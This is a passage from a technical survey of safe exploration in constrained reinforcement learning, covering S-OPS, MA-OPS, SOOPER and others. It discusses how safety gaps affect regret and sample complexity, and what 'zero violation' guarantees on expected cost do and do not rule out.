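| 5 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 2.2 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 or less | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta = 1$, an agent that knows nothing about a policy can still try it in one in nine episodes. The data from these trials lower $w$, which lets the agent try the policy more often.

Francesco Emanuele Stradi and co-authors introduced this rule in their 2025 algorithm S-OPS. To calculate $w$, S-OPS multiplies the highest plausible cost of each state-action pair by the highest probability of visiting it under any model in the model set, then adds up the results. Rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the transition probabilities and the distribution of costs must stay the same.

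### Why a small safety gap slows learning

The difference $\alpha - \beta$ is the *safety gap* of the known policy. Rearranging the formula for $\lambda$ gives the average number of safe episodes the agent needs for each trial of the new policy:

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} = \frac{w-\alpha}{\alpha-\beta} .$$

At $w = 5$, this is 3 episodes for a gap of 1 and 30 for a gap of 0.1. The safe policy incurs less cost than the limit allows, and the agent in effect uses the difference to explore. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove that the regret of S-OPS grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}/(\alpha-\beta)$. The earlier analysis had the square of the gap in the denominator when the gap was below 1.

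A small gap increases the number of samples needed even when the agent can experiment freely and only has to end up with a safe policy. Let $\rho$ be the largest gap that any policy achieves, and suppose the agent knows expected costs to within an error $\eta$. To be sure of meeting the limit, it must aim for an expected cost of $\alpha - \eta$. It can do this by mixing the best safe policy with the policy that has the largest gap, giving the second a weight of $\eta/\rho$. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the mixing loses up to $H\eta/\rho$ in expected reward. To lose no more than $\epsilon$, the agent therefore needs $\eta \le \epsilon\rho/H$, and the number of samples grows with $1/\eta^2$.

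This agrees with the bounds in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026). If the final policy may exceed the limit by $\epsilon$, the agent needs about $|S||A|H^3/\epsilon^2$ samples, as in an environment without constraints. If it has to meet the limit exactly, the bound rises to

$$\frac{|S||A|H^5}{\epsilon^2\rho^2} .$$

No algorithm can avoid this dependence on the gap. For discounted rewards, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a lower bound on the number of samples proportional to $|S||A|/\big((1-\gamma)^5\rho^2\epsilon^2\big)$ when the agent can sample any state-action pair at will. Reducing $\rho$ from 1 to 0.1 thus multiplies this bound by 100, even though the agent does not have to learn safely in this setting. For long-run average rewards, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*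 (2025) gives an upper bound that also contains $1/\rho^2$. Its algorithm tightens the limit by $\epsilon\rho/32$ during planning.

When the agent also has to stay within the limit in every episode, both gaps matter. Zuo and Stradi prove that the regret of any such algorithm must, in some environments, be at least proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{(\alpha-\beta)\,\rho} .$$

The second term comes from two environments that differ only in which of two promising actions has low cost. A policy that is safe in both can take these actions in only a small share of episodes, roughly $(\alpha-\beta)/\rho$. Each trial provides information proportional to $\rho^2$, so an average episode provides only about $(\alpha-\beta)\rho$. Until the agent can tell the environments apart, it has to keep accepting the safe policy's lower reward.

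The new algorithm, MA-OPS, matches this bound up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. It first looks for a better safe policy to fall back on. While collecting data, it estimates the largest possible gap optimistically and its candidate's gap pessimistically, and it mixes the candidate with the original safe policy. It stops searching once it has a policy whose gap is at least half the optimistic estimate, and uses that policy in the mixing rule from then on.

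Considering only the factors that depend on $K$ and the gaps, the bound for a million episodes, a known gap of 0.01 and a largest gap of 0.1 is about 11,000 for MA-OPS and 100,000 for S-OPS. But the remaining factors are large enough that, with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and both gaps equal to 1, the MA-OPS bound falls below the greatest possible loss only after more than 50 million episodes, even without constants and logarithms.

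### Bounded violation and limits on single steps

An agent that doesn't know any safe policy can't be guaranteed to stay within the limit from the start. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, gives a weaker guarantee when the agent knows the expected cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. The agent aims below the limit by a margin that shrinks over time, and its total excess cost stays below a constant however many episodes it runs.

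The guarantee allows later savings to offset earlier violations, and its constant can be very large. In the example with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a gap of 1, it is about 400 million, again ignoring constant factors and logarithms. That would allow the largest possible excess, 8 per episode, for the first 50 million episodes. According to Zuo and Stradi, a 2025 algorithm called CV-OPS keeps total violations bounded without letting savings offset them and without any known safe policy, but its bound grows with $1/\rho^4$.

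*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives both kinds of guarantee for an agent with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. If the agent knows a strictly safe policy, it never exceeds the limit, even if it has to estimate that policy's cost first. Otherwise, its total violation is bounded by a constant. One of the paper's algorithms explores safely before anyone has decided how to weigh the goals, and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting without collecting more data.

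Their framework also covers "stepwise" limits, which restrict the expected cost at a particular time step. The expected cost is still an average over the states the agent might be in at that time, so an agent with a 1% chance of being in a state where it incurs a cost of 1, and no cost otherwise, meets a stepwise limit of 0.01.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. The average cost of each action the agent takes must be within the limit, so a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another. The safe actions form a set much like Roderick and colleagues' closed sets, except that it covers a fixed number of steps and contains only actions that meet the limit.

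Their algorithm, SVAE, doesn't need a safe policy to start with, so it violates the limit while it learns which actions are safe. In some environments, the limit makes learning easier. If the limit rules out every action with random results, the agent has less noise to average out, and its regret may grow only with powers of $\log K$.

The table shows how the bounds depend on $K$ and the two gaps, where $g=\alpha-\beta$. It omits logarithms and the size of the environment. All the guarantees hold with high probability.

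| Algorithm | What the agent knows about safety beforehand | Regret | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | Only the limit | $\sqrt{K}$ | Up to $\sqrt{K}$, no offsetting |
| OptPess-LP (2021) | A strictly safe policy and its cost | $\sqrt{K}/g + 1/\min(g,g^2)$ | None in any episode |
| OptPess-PrimalDual (2021) | The cost of an unknown safe policy | $\sqrt{K}/g + 1/g^2$ | Constant, with offsetting |
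| DOPE (2021) | A strictly safe policy and its cost | $\sqrt{K}/g$, plus terms that don't grow with $K$ | None in any episode |
| MA-OPS (2026) | A strictly safe policy and a bound on its cost | $\sqrt{K}/\rho + 1/(g\rho)$ | None in any episode |
| SVAE (2026) | Only the limit | $\sqrt{K}$ at worst | Up to $\sqrt{K}$, counted at each step |

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) introduced DOPE+, which came after DOPE and before MA-OPS. DOPE+ also never exceeds the limit, and its regret bound grows more slowly with episode length than DOPE's. The bound is still larger than the lower bound for unconstrained problems by a factor of about $H\sqrt{|S|}/g$, which is 32 for 10 states, 10 steps and a gap of 1.

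### Continuous states

These algorithms keep separate estimates for every state and action, which is impossible for a car whose position and speed vary continuously. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, apply optimism about reward and pessimism about cost to continuous states with an algorithm called SOOPER. In their model, the next state is $f(s,a)$ plus random noise, and the agent doesn't know the function $f$. After $n$ episodes, it has a prediction $\mu_n$ with uncertainty $\sigma_n$, and it considers these dynamics plausible:

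$$\mathcal{F}_n = \big\{ \tilde f : |\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le b_n\, \sigma_n(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s,a \big\} .$$

The factor $b_n$ makes the set wide enough to contain the true $f$ with the required confidence. The agent considers only functions that belong to this set and all earlier ones.

The known safe policy is a *policy prior*, which a designer can train in a simulator or on recorded data. Before taking an action, the agent makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes that action and then follows the prior. It adds this estimate to the discounted cost already incurred in the episode. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior chooses the action. For example, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 3, but not one with an estimate of 5.

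This uses the prior policy more selectively than a coin toss before the episode would, because the agent can follow its new policy as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within the limit.

The algorithm trains the new policy in episodes simulated with its own model of the dynamics. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid such situations when it can do better. Standard methods for unconstrained problems can train the new policy. A bonus for uncertain states and actions encourages exploration.

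The theory makes four main assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian and has the same variance everywhere.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs are Lipschitz continuous, and the designer knows the constants.
- The designer knows how irregular $f$ can be relative to a chosen kernel, as with SafeMDP.
- The prior meets the limit in every model that is plausible at the start, and from every state its expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

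The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because the new policy may hand over control in situations the prior would never have entered. For example, a controller that drives slowly and carefully may be worse than the best policy at recovering from a skid.

Under these assumptions, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The regret over $N$ episodes is at most proportional to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. This bound guarantees that the average regret approaches zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. Very smooth kernels satisfy this condition, but rougher ones may not.

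In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the kernel model with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They trained priors on deliberately inaccurate versions of five simulated tasks, then continued learning on the correct versions, with five random seeds per task. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks and earned at least about as much reward as any of the three comparison methods that also stayed within it. It also stayed within the limit on a balancing task where the agent saw only small greyscale images, and when the prior was learned from 2 million recorded steps.

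In the most realistic test, SOOPER drove a real remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, sending commands 60 times a second. Over five runs with different seeds, the final policy earned roughly twice as much reward as the prior policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

These results are good evidence that falling back on a cautious policy works on real hardware. They don't test the theorem, because neural networks can agree with one another and still be wrong. Because the limit is on expected cost, meeting it doesn't show that the car never hit a tyre. Wendl and colleagues say that limiting the probability of entering particular states and learning without resets are open problems.

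### What an average can hide

"Zero violation" in this literature means that the expected cost is within the limit in every episode, so crashes can still happen. Suppose a crash costs 1, the limit is 0.01 and the known policy never crashes. The mixing rule then lets a helicopter try a completely unknown policy with probability 0.01 in each episode. Even if that policy is certain to crash, this counts as zero violation, because the limit applies to the cost averaged over the random choice of policy.

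Like a fixed risk per step, such risks add up over many episodes. This may be acceptable for a fleet of cheap drones, but not for an agent that cannot restart after a crash.

The designer of a constrained MDP can choose a stricter limit, such as one on every step, which prevents an agent from making up for a dangerous action with harmless ones. But if this limit still applies to the action's average cost, a limit of 0.01 allows a 1% chance of a crash at every step, so the risk accumulates. Enforcing the limit from the start also requires more knowledge. According to Zuo and colleagues, earlier work that achieved zero step-wise violation assumed that the agent initially knew the support of every state-action pair and a set of safe actions.

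If the limit is zero, the agent must have no chance of incurring any cost, because costs are never negative. No policy can then be *strictly* safe, because that would require an expected cost below zero. The safety gap is therefore zero, and the mixing weight is 1 for every policy with a positive pessimistic cost. The amount added for uncertainty stays positive after any finite number of samples, so the agent repeats its safe policy forever.

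A very small positive limit avoids this deadlock, but learning becomes slow. Neither gap can be larger than the limit $\alpha$, so the term $1/(g\rho)$ in the bound for MA-OPS is at least $1/\alpha^2$, which is a million when $\alpha = 0.001$. To learn under a limit of exactly zero, the agent has to rule out dangerous outcomes altogether, which requires knowing the supports or a minimum transition probability.
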